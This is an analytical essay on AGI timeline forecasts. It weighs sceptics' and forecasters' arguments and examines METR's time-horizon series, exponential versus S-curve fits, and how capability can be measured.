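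Marcus also thinks high test scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. In February, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, answered a Nature essay which claimed that AGI had already arrived. They cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen before. This does not mean that pigeons reason abstractly. They also describe a comparison in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

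The pigeons show that success on a test does not prove understanding, but they are not evidence that LLMs lack it. The news ratings are more useful because they show overconfidence, which is a fault in the models' behaviour regardless of what goes on inside them.

Marcus has not changed his mind either. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November, Marcus (2026) complained that LLMs are unreliable and follow instructions poorly, though he admitted that high company valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. The essay is mostly about finance and does not discuss that autumn's results in mathematics, the recent evidence that is hardest to reconcile with his position. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes an earlier talk in which he called scaling laws "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", not properties of the universe. He is right, but Moore's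 law lasted more than fifty years, so the comparison gives no reason to expect scaling to fail soon.

Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, in which 76% considered scaling current AI approaches "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The question was about method, so a researcher who expected one new idea to produce AGI by 2030 could give the same answer as one who expected nothing before 2100. The meaning of "current approaches" was also changing, because the first reasoning models were only months old. The answers came too early to reflect anything that happened in 2026.

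Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 overview of researchers trying other methods, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The researchers are all convinced that human minds have some basic ingredient that more text and computation cannot supply. They may be right, but their belief is no basis for predicting when progress will slow.

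### Later than the boldest forecasts

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away and that AI agents "just don't work". He changed his mind about agents within three months. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence", but still advised programmers to watch them closely because they make wrong assumptions, build on them without checking and rarely ask for clarification.

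The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026) reports his example of an agent that built a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* reports that by October he was describing a small group of professionals who feel "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", while most see only a modest benefit. He gave no new date for AGI there, but his change of mind about agents suggests that his earlier estimate of a decade may no longer reflect his view.

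The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews leading AI researchers, set out the case for a later date in more detail in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025). He notes that companies pay for practice environments that teach their models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they may one day need, because they learn on the job. Patel reasons that training models on particular skills is pointless if they will soon learn on the job too, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

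Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training run, as would the next small task, whereas a human assistant could learn from a few corrections.

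Models cannot do this because of how they store what they learn. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model's knowledge sits in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Training a model on something new can overwrite what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies adjust the weights in large blocks before they release a model, and a user's correction during a conversation doesn't change them.

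Models also need far more data than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person encounters about 200 million words or parts of words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. He concludes that models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data, and that it is unclear whether they have become much more efficient learners.

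Patel's choice between pointless training and distant AGI is too strict, because teaching a common skill once might be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and similar tools but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes another possibility, in which a model keeps six months of work in its *context window*, the text it can take into account at once, and never needs to change its weights. If that works, learning on the job will arrive gradually as context windows grow, and there may be no single moment when a new ability appears.

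In December 2025 Patel expected AGI "in the next decade or two". Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He cited METR's report on Anthropic and, above all, AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

However, Patel kept much of his earlier diagnosis. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve a famous mathematical problem cannot edit his videos. An Anthropic researcher had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to learning on the job, but in late November Patel still described the lack of such learning as a drag on what models can do. He now thinks, though, that AI can automate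 AI research without learning on the job, and that the automated research will then supply the missing abilities.

### Slow effects from a capable technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue about AI's effects, not its future capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming autonomous agents in it, and reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. They do not use "normal" to mean unimportant, and in an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan denies that they are sceptics about AI at all. He says the effects of a rise in capability will take decades because so many things have to go right first.

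Narayanan and Kapoor's position does not depend on how impressive the latest model is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had adopted the position because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it. One of the essays they list as foundations in *At a glance* argues that AGI is not a milestone, because no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects.

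In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously, though he denies that any laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work. His position is the same as in 2025, but he now says what would make it wrong. It would be easier to test if he said how large a speed-up would count as a discontinuity. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but it might not be large enough.

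In a 2025 essay, Patel disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about why AI had spread slowly. He argues that skilled immigrants join an economy almost immediately, and that an AI that worked like a skilled person would be even easier to hire, since it could read a company's files in minutes. In his view, firms had kept their workers because the models lacked necessary abilities. If he is right, adoption could be quick once models have those abilities, but it would remain slow if slow institutions are the main cause.

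### The argument, premise by premise

No one in this debate states the "no leap" argument in full. The version below draws on Marcus and on Patel's earlier view.

1. Superintelligence within a few years requires AI to gain new kinds of ability.
2. Progress so far has brought more of the same kind of ability.
3. More of the same kind does not justify a forecast of a new kind.
4. Anyone who makes such a forecast therefore owes evidence of a leap, in the sense of a new kind of ability.

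The argument applies to forecasts of superintelligence, but not to forecasts of steady exponential growth, which need no leap. To reach superintelligence, AI would have to learn unfamiliar work quickly and choose good questions as well as answer them. Most observers think present systems do neither well.

Patel tries to get round this requirement in his new forecast. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics AI already excels at, where success comes from great persistence and combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's LLMs. A friend who works in AI believes researchers could have invented it two years earlier. Patel adds that AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Solving long lists of well-defined problems is therefore worth more to them than to mathematicians, who want to understand their subject.

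In 2025 Patel rejected this argument. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build AGI, after human researchers had failed for most of a century. The mathematics results since then are good evidence that AI can solve hard, well-defined problems, but they don't show that it can find the missing method of learning. Patel's forecast still depends on a new kind of ability, which he expects automated research to produce.

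Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of Patel's account of the near future, including that research will speed up, but rejects its conclusion. He expects that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips, and that this will make experiments far easier. He does not expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature".

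The claim that AI progress has only brought more of the same is harder to defend after 2026. Patel recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Patel says that in autumn 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a million-dollar prize. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have since proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the seven.

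Whether this is a new kind of ability depends on the description. Earlier systems did not have the ability if it means "proving theorems that have defeated human mathematicians for decades", but they had a weaker form of it if it means "finding a proof that a computer can check". Both descriptions are accurate, so after a success a sceptic can always choose the second and an enthusiast the first.

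Karpathy's threshold can be read in the same two ways. He went from dismissing agents to relying on them within weeks, which felt like a sudden change. But steady gains in accuracy could have the same effect, so a new kind of ability isn't needed to explain his experience. His account is some evidence against Marcus's explanation, though, because he thought the models' intelligence had moved well ahead of the tools around them.

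Sceptics have often changed their standards after AI met them, and Patel defends some of these changes. He writes that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. When it did not, he concluded that he had misunderstood what such work requires. Changing a standard is reasonable when a test has failed to predict the practical result it stood for, but less so when the critic never named a result. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors accuse the other side of shifting standards too, since some recent definitions of AGI require only broad success on benchmarks, while older ones required flexibility in unfamiliar situations.

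A sceptic can avoid the problem by naming a missing ability in advance. Patel quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions" or find profound new fields of mathematics. This sets a limit that future systems could clearly exceed. Patel correctly replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability, but that doesn't show what AI will need for other kinds of discovery.

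The sceptics' strongest reply is that AI's most striking successes are concentrated in tasks whose results can be verified. The reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and at first it ran to 17.4 million lines. Few other fields have a comparable way to check work. In June, before his reversal, Patel added that a task must also be easy to repeat. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same change to a thousand copies of a program, but they cannot all buy the same item from a real online shop, because the shop would detect and block them. He gave this as one reason AI had improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through.

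Patel now answers that AI research is verifiable too, because researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he responds to, objects that choosing a measure that a system cannot exploit is most of the work of building AGI. Patel's best reply is that improvements in AI tend to spread to other tasks. Reasoning models first learned on school mathematics and simple coding problems before becoming useful in many other areas, and the transformer began as a tool for translation. Slow progress on everyday computer use is a reason to doubt that improvements spread to every task.

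The remaining premise, that more of the same does not justify a forecast of something new, holds in some cases and fails in others. The rating of the Go program AlphaGo climbed steeply between 2014 and 2017, but that was no reason to expect the program to write essays soon. LLMs are a harder case, because the growth in computation between GPT-2 and GPT-4 brought abilities that looked new. Still, forecasters have not been able to predict from scaling which new abilities would appear or when, and a dated forecast of superintelligence requires predicting both.

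One objection to MacAskill and Moorhouse rests on the same premise. They expect AI to surpass even the best human researchers in nearly every field, and their evidence includes rising scores on multiple-choice science questions, short machine-learning problems and software repairs. Psychologists check that an intelligence test's scores predict performance elsewhere before they treat it as a guide to wider ability, but few people have done this for AI benchmarks. These benchmarks also leave out much of what research involves. If AI did a fifth of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the researcher would get only 25% more done.

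In 2025 sceptics could also cite a newly written mathematics test on which the best model scored 25% and all the others less than 5%, but that example is now out of date. The gap between test scores and research ability remains, but predicting that models will keep failing a particular test carries considerable risk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, the public, AI experts and Todd himself all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

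### Who has to prove what

For forecasts covering the next year or two, the burden of proof is on the sceptics. Progress has continued despite several predictions that it would slow, so anyone who expects it to stop soon should name the cause and roughly when it will take effect. Marcus compares AI to a baby, which doubles its weight in four months but does not keep doubling it until college. That comparison gives no reason to think that AI is near the end of its growth.

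Forecasters of superintelligence by 2030 have more to prove. They need evidence either that a new kind of ability has already appeared or that automated research can create one. Faster progress at Anthropic supports them only in part, because a company can work faster without discovering anything of a new kind. Patel has proposed a mechanism worth taking seriously, but so far the evidence that it would lead to superintelligence comes mostly from mathematics.

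LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot lead to human-level intelligence is as bold as the forecasts he rejects. Listing their current failures cannot prove it, since models have overcome many earlier failures. He would need to show why more computation, longer context windows or training on video would not help, or build a system that learns in ways LLMs cannot. He told an audience in June that his company's work would not produce results next year, so he will probably not have that evidence soon.

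The claim that no leap has been *shown* is also easier to defend than the claim that none has *happened*. A sceptic can fairly refuse to rely on a company's internal results that outsiders cannot check, but this is not evidence that the unreleased models are ordinary.

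## Whether the record fits an exponential or an S-curve

METR's time horizons are the longest public record of AI progress on a single scale, so most arguments about the shape of the curve refer to them. Kwa and colleagues published the first version in March 2025, which showed horizons doubling about every seven months. METR has changed the series three times since.

### METR's series since 2025

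In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time for the whole series stayed at 196 days, but recent growth looked faster. Horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161), compared with 165 days on the old tasks, and every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109. METR gave no interval for the 89-day estimate.

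Some of this apparent speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Lowering early estimates and raising late ones makes the line steeper, even though the models haven't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Because doubling times depend on the tasks as well as the models, a 20% difference in doubling time between two suites means little.

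But the doubling time had started to shorten before METR changed the tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, but GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

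In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a few odd results from swinging a fitted curve. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12, a small change compared with the estimate's uncertainty.

The third change came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially on the new suite, though models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. The new doubling time lies between METR's two January figures for recent years,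 so it gives no sign of a slowdown, but it isn't good evidence of a further speed-up either, because the tasks are different.

The table gives 50% horizons on the January suite. The first five are from before the March correction.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
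| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. The usual four- to sixfold gap would put its 50% horizon between 16 and 24 hours. Naam also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the strongest available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd got this figure by converting scores on Anthropic's internal index into task lengths, and nobody has checked it against timed tasks.

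### Why long horizons are so uncertain

METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to estimate the model's horizon. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left little to mark an upper limit. This makes the interval lopsided. The central estimate is about 2.4 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate.

A simplified case shows how few results can decide the matter. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. Suppose they all took exactly eight hours, and a model's success rate falls with task length as in the earlier example (a β of 0.6). If the model solves 19 of the 31, the formula gives a horizon of about 14 hours. With 22 successes it gives 22 hours, and with 25 it gives 42. Solving six more tasks triples the horizon, and a model could gain or lose several of those six by luck.

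Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But the models soon improved, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a more extreme example. It covers a different measure, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The available tests were too easy to show where the model starts to fail, and the first estimate was 150 minutes. The analysts then added ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail them all. That assumption may well be right, but it cut the estimate about eightfold, to about 19 minutes, without any new measurements.

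The human times for the longest tasks are also poorly supported. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. If it estimated twelve hours for work that takes eight, the newest models would look more capable than they are and the curve would seem to bend upwards. Estimates that were too low would hide progress and make the curve seem to flatten.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues more broadly that the tasks are contrived and the sample of human testers is very small and biased, so we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace workers. If he is right, the choice between an exponential and an S-curve matters less, because either curve would describe a quantity of little importance. It would still be worth knowing which curve fits, because many forecasts start from this graph.

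### A sigmoid through the same points

The most detailed attempt to fit an S-curve to METR's data came from three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted this curve to the 50% horizons:

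h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date and σ is the logistic function from METR's formula, applied to release date instead of task length. The fitted parameters are γ, the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂, which set how fast the curve rises and when. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared. Kwa and colleagues had also fitted a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future.

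A curve alone gives no reason for a slowdown, so Ge and colleagues proposed one. They suggest that AI has had two waves of progress. Larger models and more data drove the first, which faded as scaling became too expensive. The second began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024. Their two-part model is:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

The base ability b and the reasoning ability r each follow their own S-curve over time, and r is zero for a model without reasoning. Most importantly, the parts multiply. If γ₂ were 9, for example, fully developed reasoning would make any model's horizon ten times longer, whether it started at one minute or one hour. Ge and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that reasoning greatly improves a strong base model but is useless without one.

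The fit put the inflection point for base ability on 21 November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview came out, and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. On this account, the long exponential was two S-curves, with the second taking over as the first levelled off. Epoch AI has some evidence that there were two curves. It found a speed-up mostly in fields where companies can most easily train models to reason. The only measure that showed no speed-up tests models without outside tools. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could have been missed. None of this evidence shows when the second curve will level off.

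### What the theorem proves

Ge and colleagues also prove a result about stacked S-curves in general. They simplify the model to a product of k sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced, a distance α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), with α at least 2

Each sigmoid grows roughly like eˣ until its inflection point and then stays close to 1. Before the first inflection point all k of them are growing, so the product grows like eᵏˣ. After the last one, the product stays between a quarter and its ceiling of 1. In between it is approximately:

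f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) · (k − x/α)²)

The paper interprets this as exponential progress that continues until the final component levels off. If that is right, a long exponential record would not show that the growth was about to end, which is a good reason to distrust extrapolation.

The formula supports a weaker conclusion, that an attentive observer would get some warning before growth ends. The growth rate, which is the slope of the logarithm of f, is k − x/α in the middle period, so it falls steadily from k to zero. With three components, the doubling time rises to one and a half times its original length after the first levels off and three times after the second. On a logarithmic chart, the curve therefore bends downwards well before the end. METR's series has bent upwards instead, with doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024.

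The theorem that Ge and colleagues proved describes the record badly because every component in it grows from the start, even one that nobody has invented yet. The two-part model they fitted avoids this with a "1 +" in its formula, which the theorem leaves out. Before reasoning arrives, the factor containing the "1 +" equals 1 and contributes no growth. When reasoning takes off, the factor grows and the model can reproduce a speed-up.

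The underlying idea is sound even without the theorem. If a new method arrived every two years, multiplied horizons by ten and then produced no further gains, the record would look like a steady exponential until a replacement failed to arrive and growth stopped.

### Why the two fits disagree

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their *mean squared error*, the average squared gap between the horizon a curve predicts for each AI model and the one METR measured. They also tried a two-part model with exponentials in place of S-curves, and one with splines, flexible curves that can take almost any shape.

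| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model, splines | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 |

The figures make sense if the horizons are in minutes. Their square roots then give a typical error of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and about 18 for METR's exponential. The smaller error isn't clear evidence for the sigmoid, because the two curves were fitted by different criteria. Ge and colleagues chose their sigmoid to minimize the squared error in minutes, while METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which keeps the proportional errors small.

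The difference matters a lot when the data run from seconds to hours. METR put GPT-2's horizon at two seconds. A curve that predicted two minutes would be wrong by a factor of 60 but would add only about 4 to the sum of squared errors, measured in minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes on the original suite, so a curve that missed it by 10% would add about 300. On a logarithmic scale, the miss on GPT-2 counts about 1,800 times as much as the miss on Codex-Max.

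A fit that minimizes squared error in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. A sigmoid with its inflection point in June 2025 that also passes close to Codex-Max must have risen very steeply before then. That curve puts GPT-4's horizon at only seconds, though METR measured more than five minutes, and GPT-2's at far less than a thousandth of a second.

Measuring errors in logarithms suits this question better than measuring them in minutes. The dispute is about growth rates, which are proportional by definition, and the measurement errors are roughly proportional too. The original interval for Codex-Max, for example, ran from 81 to 411 minutes. Measuring errors in minutes gives the most weight to the newest models, whose horizons METR knows least precisely.

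The table also suggests that the fitting method matters more than the shape of the curve. The two-part model with exponentials can match METR's curve almost exactly by making the reasoning part negligible, so its error should have been little or no larger than METR's if both had been fitted in the same way. It is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success rates on individual tasks, then scored them on horizons. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that their models have more parameters.

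The high R² of METR's regression is good evidence of past growth but poor evidence about what happened in the last few months. R² was 0.98, meaning that the straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons. But horizons doubled about eleven times from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the last one or two models had reached only half the horizon the line predicted, they would have been off by one doubling out of eleven, and R² would barely have changed.

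The data that Ge and colleagues used did contain a small slowdown. From OpenAI's o3, in April 2025, to Codex-Max, in November, horizons rose from 94 to 173 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 247 days. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after Codex-Max, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same suite. Measured from o3 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is about 137 days. Adding one model turns the slowdown into a speed-up, so neither was well established. METR published the Opus 4.5 result in December, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but Opus 4.5 is not among the preprint's 15 models.

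### The ceiling and the models released since

The inflection date is enough to work out roughly where the sigmoid levels off, because the ceiling is twice the curve's height at that date. The logistic function has slope σ(1 − σ) and second derivative σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ). The curve inflects where the second derivative changes sign, which happens only when σ equals one half. At that point, h is half of the ceiling γ.

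On the original suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes for 6 June. The ceiling is twice that, about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours, and no later model should exceed it by much.

Claude Opus 4.5's central estimate was already above the ceiling, though its interval was wide enough to leave some doubt. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the preprint, has a central estimate three and a half times the ceiling, and the lower end of its interval is also well above it.

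This comparison is slightly unfair, because METR measured Opus 4.6 on the January suite, which gives recent models longer horizons. Repeating the calculation with that suite's figures for o3 and GPT-5 raises the ceiling to about 5.4 hours, just above Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is still more than twice as high, but the lower end of its interval now falls slightly below the ceiling, so its result alone isn't conclusive. Mythos Preview is nearly conclusive evidence that the single sigmoid failed within a few months of publication. If the model's 50% horizon is between 16 and 24 hours, it is at least about three times the recalculated ceiling.

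The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only after that. Both forecasts were too low. Extending the 196-day trend from Codex-Max gives a horizon of about 6.4 hours in early July, but Opus 4.6 had already reached an estimated 12 hours in February. The model's factor for reasoning can at most double after its inflection point, so if base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the model's ceiling would be no more than about 13 hours. Mythos Preview was probably above that, and the November suite shows continued growth. This evidence is less firm because it depends on horizons in the range where METR's January suite becomes unreliable.

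Ge and colleagues say that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Someone could argue that 2026 brought one, and add a third S-curve to make the theory fit the record. But if any continued growth counts as proof of a breakthrough, no data could disprove the theory. To be testable, it needs a definition of a breakthrough, set beforehand, and a way to recognise one other than by looking at the horizons.

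### Alexander's reply

In May 2026 Scott Alexander used the paper as his main example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must end, but objects that people tend to predict the end only because the curve has gone surprisingly high. He cites United Nations forecasters, who repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters, who year after year expected the growth of solar power to flatten. Both trends continued. He considers the sigmoid paper a better example of this mistake than either, because the next model released after the analysis departed from its curve.

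Alexander is right about the paper's forecast, but he chose his examples of plateau predictions because they failed. They show that people can call a plateau too early, but not how often such calls are wrong. In a counterexample he supplies himself, the airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine, each with its own limit, until it stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. Somebody who predicted a plateau shortly before that would have been correct. This history also looks much like the theory Alexander is criticising, since one technology after another sustained the trend until no new one followed.

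The failure of one S-curve is weak evidence against others. It rules out a ceiling of 3.5 hours, and probably one of 13 hours, but a ceiling of 1,000 hours would have produced nearly the same record so far.

Ge and colleagues were also more careful than Alexander's account suggests. They wrote that they meant to show how fragile existing forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous one of their own. They called continued exponential growth plausible and admitted that the assumption behind their two-part model still needed a lot of work to validate. But they went much further in the abstract, writing that the data "does not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons", and in the conclusion, where they described the increase as plateauing or possibly linear. Those stronger claims now look wrong. Their more cautious claim, that 15 data points could not exclude an S-curve, was true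 and remains true with more points. METR's warning about the ceilings of fitted S-curves applies equally to the inflection date of 6 June 2025.

For people who have no theory of what drives AI progress, Alexander recommends *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of scaling from 2019, which gives a median of another seven years. In the usual mathematical form of the rule, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting s more. The chance that this one ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, the figure he gives.

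Alexander doesn't apply the formula to longer periods. For another twenty years it gives 7/27, or 26%, so by his own default the trend will most likely end before then. The result also depends on when the trend began. If the present, faster pace started in 2024, it had lasted about 2.4 years when Alexander wrote, and the formula gives it a 55% chance of lasting two more years and an 11% chance of lasting twenty more.

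He adds that anyone who says AI will never reach some alarming level should either explain what will stop it or say why Lindy's law doesn't apply. That is a reasonable demand, and people who expect the trend to reach that level in twenty years should meet it too.

### Two years and twenty

For the next two years, an exponential is the better working assumption. No specific plateau that anyone predicted has arrived, and the newest suite shows no slowing on the tasks where models do best. But even over two years, exponential growth could lead to very different results depending on the doubling time. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and applies each of METR's doubling times until February 2028, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

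| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (whole series) | 13 times | about one working month |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 48 times | about three and a half months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 suite) | 100 times | about seven months |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 295 times | about 21 months |

The starting point is uncertain as well. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, which is about two years of growth at the slowest of these rates. A forecaster can say with some confidence that horizons on METR's kind of task will be much longer in 2028, but the data can't support a forecast of whether they will be nearer a month or a year.

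An S-curve would be hard to detect in that time. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the ceiling is a thousand times today's level, the S-curve would be only about 9% below the exponential after two years, far too little to detect with intervals this wide. With a ceiling a hundred times today's level, it would be about half as high as the exponential, and a single model's result might still not show the gap. A ceiling usually becomes detectable only once models are about halfway to it.

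Twenty years at the same rate would mean about 67 doublings. Any ceiling anyone has reason to propose, including limits set by the supply of money and chips, would fall within that range, and the points measured so far would fit almost all of them equally well. Better curve-fitting can't distinguish between them, because the data don't contain the necessary information. Alexander's airspeed example suggests studying how the technology works instead, since an engineer who understood ramjets could have worked out their top speed without fitting a curve to the record.

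## How a leap could be measured, and whether any model has made one

Lewis objects to calling any model a big leap on the grounds that no measure of AI capability has a unit of constant size. The same objection applies equally to school exams. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. That doesn't mean she is 50% better, or that the gap between them is twice the gap between the second pupil and a third who got 3.

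### Rankings without distances

Statisticians would call the maths test an *ordinal* scale, because it only ranks people. Comparing the sizes of steps requires an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, which has a constant unit. Saying that something is "ten times better" requires a *ratio* scale, such as kelvins, which also has a true zero. Sprinting can be measured on a ratio scale because time over a short distance is more or less what people mean by speed, so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Football ability has no such scale. Lewis points out that Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than an ordinary professional or kick the ball ten times harder, though he could easily have had ten or more times the titles or earnings.

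Claims about AI are often made without addressing this problem. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, start from the seven-month doubling of METR's time horizons and conclude that AI systems are becoming "over three times more capable each year". By this calculation, AI would be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years, and by 2030 about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 and 200 times as capable as GPT-5. They add that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks, but Lewis's objection would still apply even if it did.

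Their figures imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-4 about 126, a difference of 19%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, originally put the same two models at 2.65 and 1.60, a difference of 66%. These two percentages are meaningless because both scales have an arbitrary zero. The factor of 25 is a meaningful ratio, since minutes have a true zero, but it only compares task lengths.

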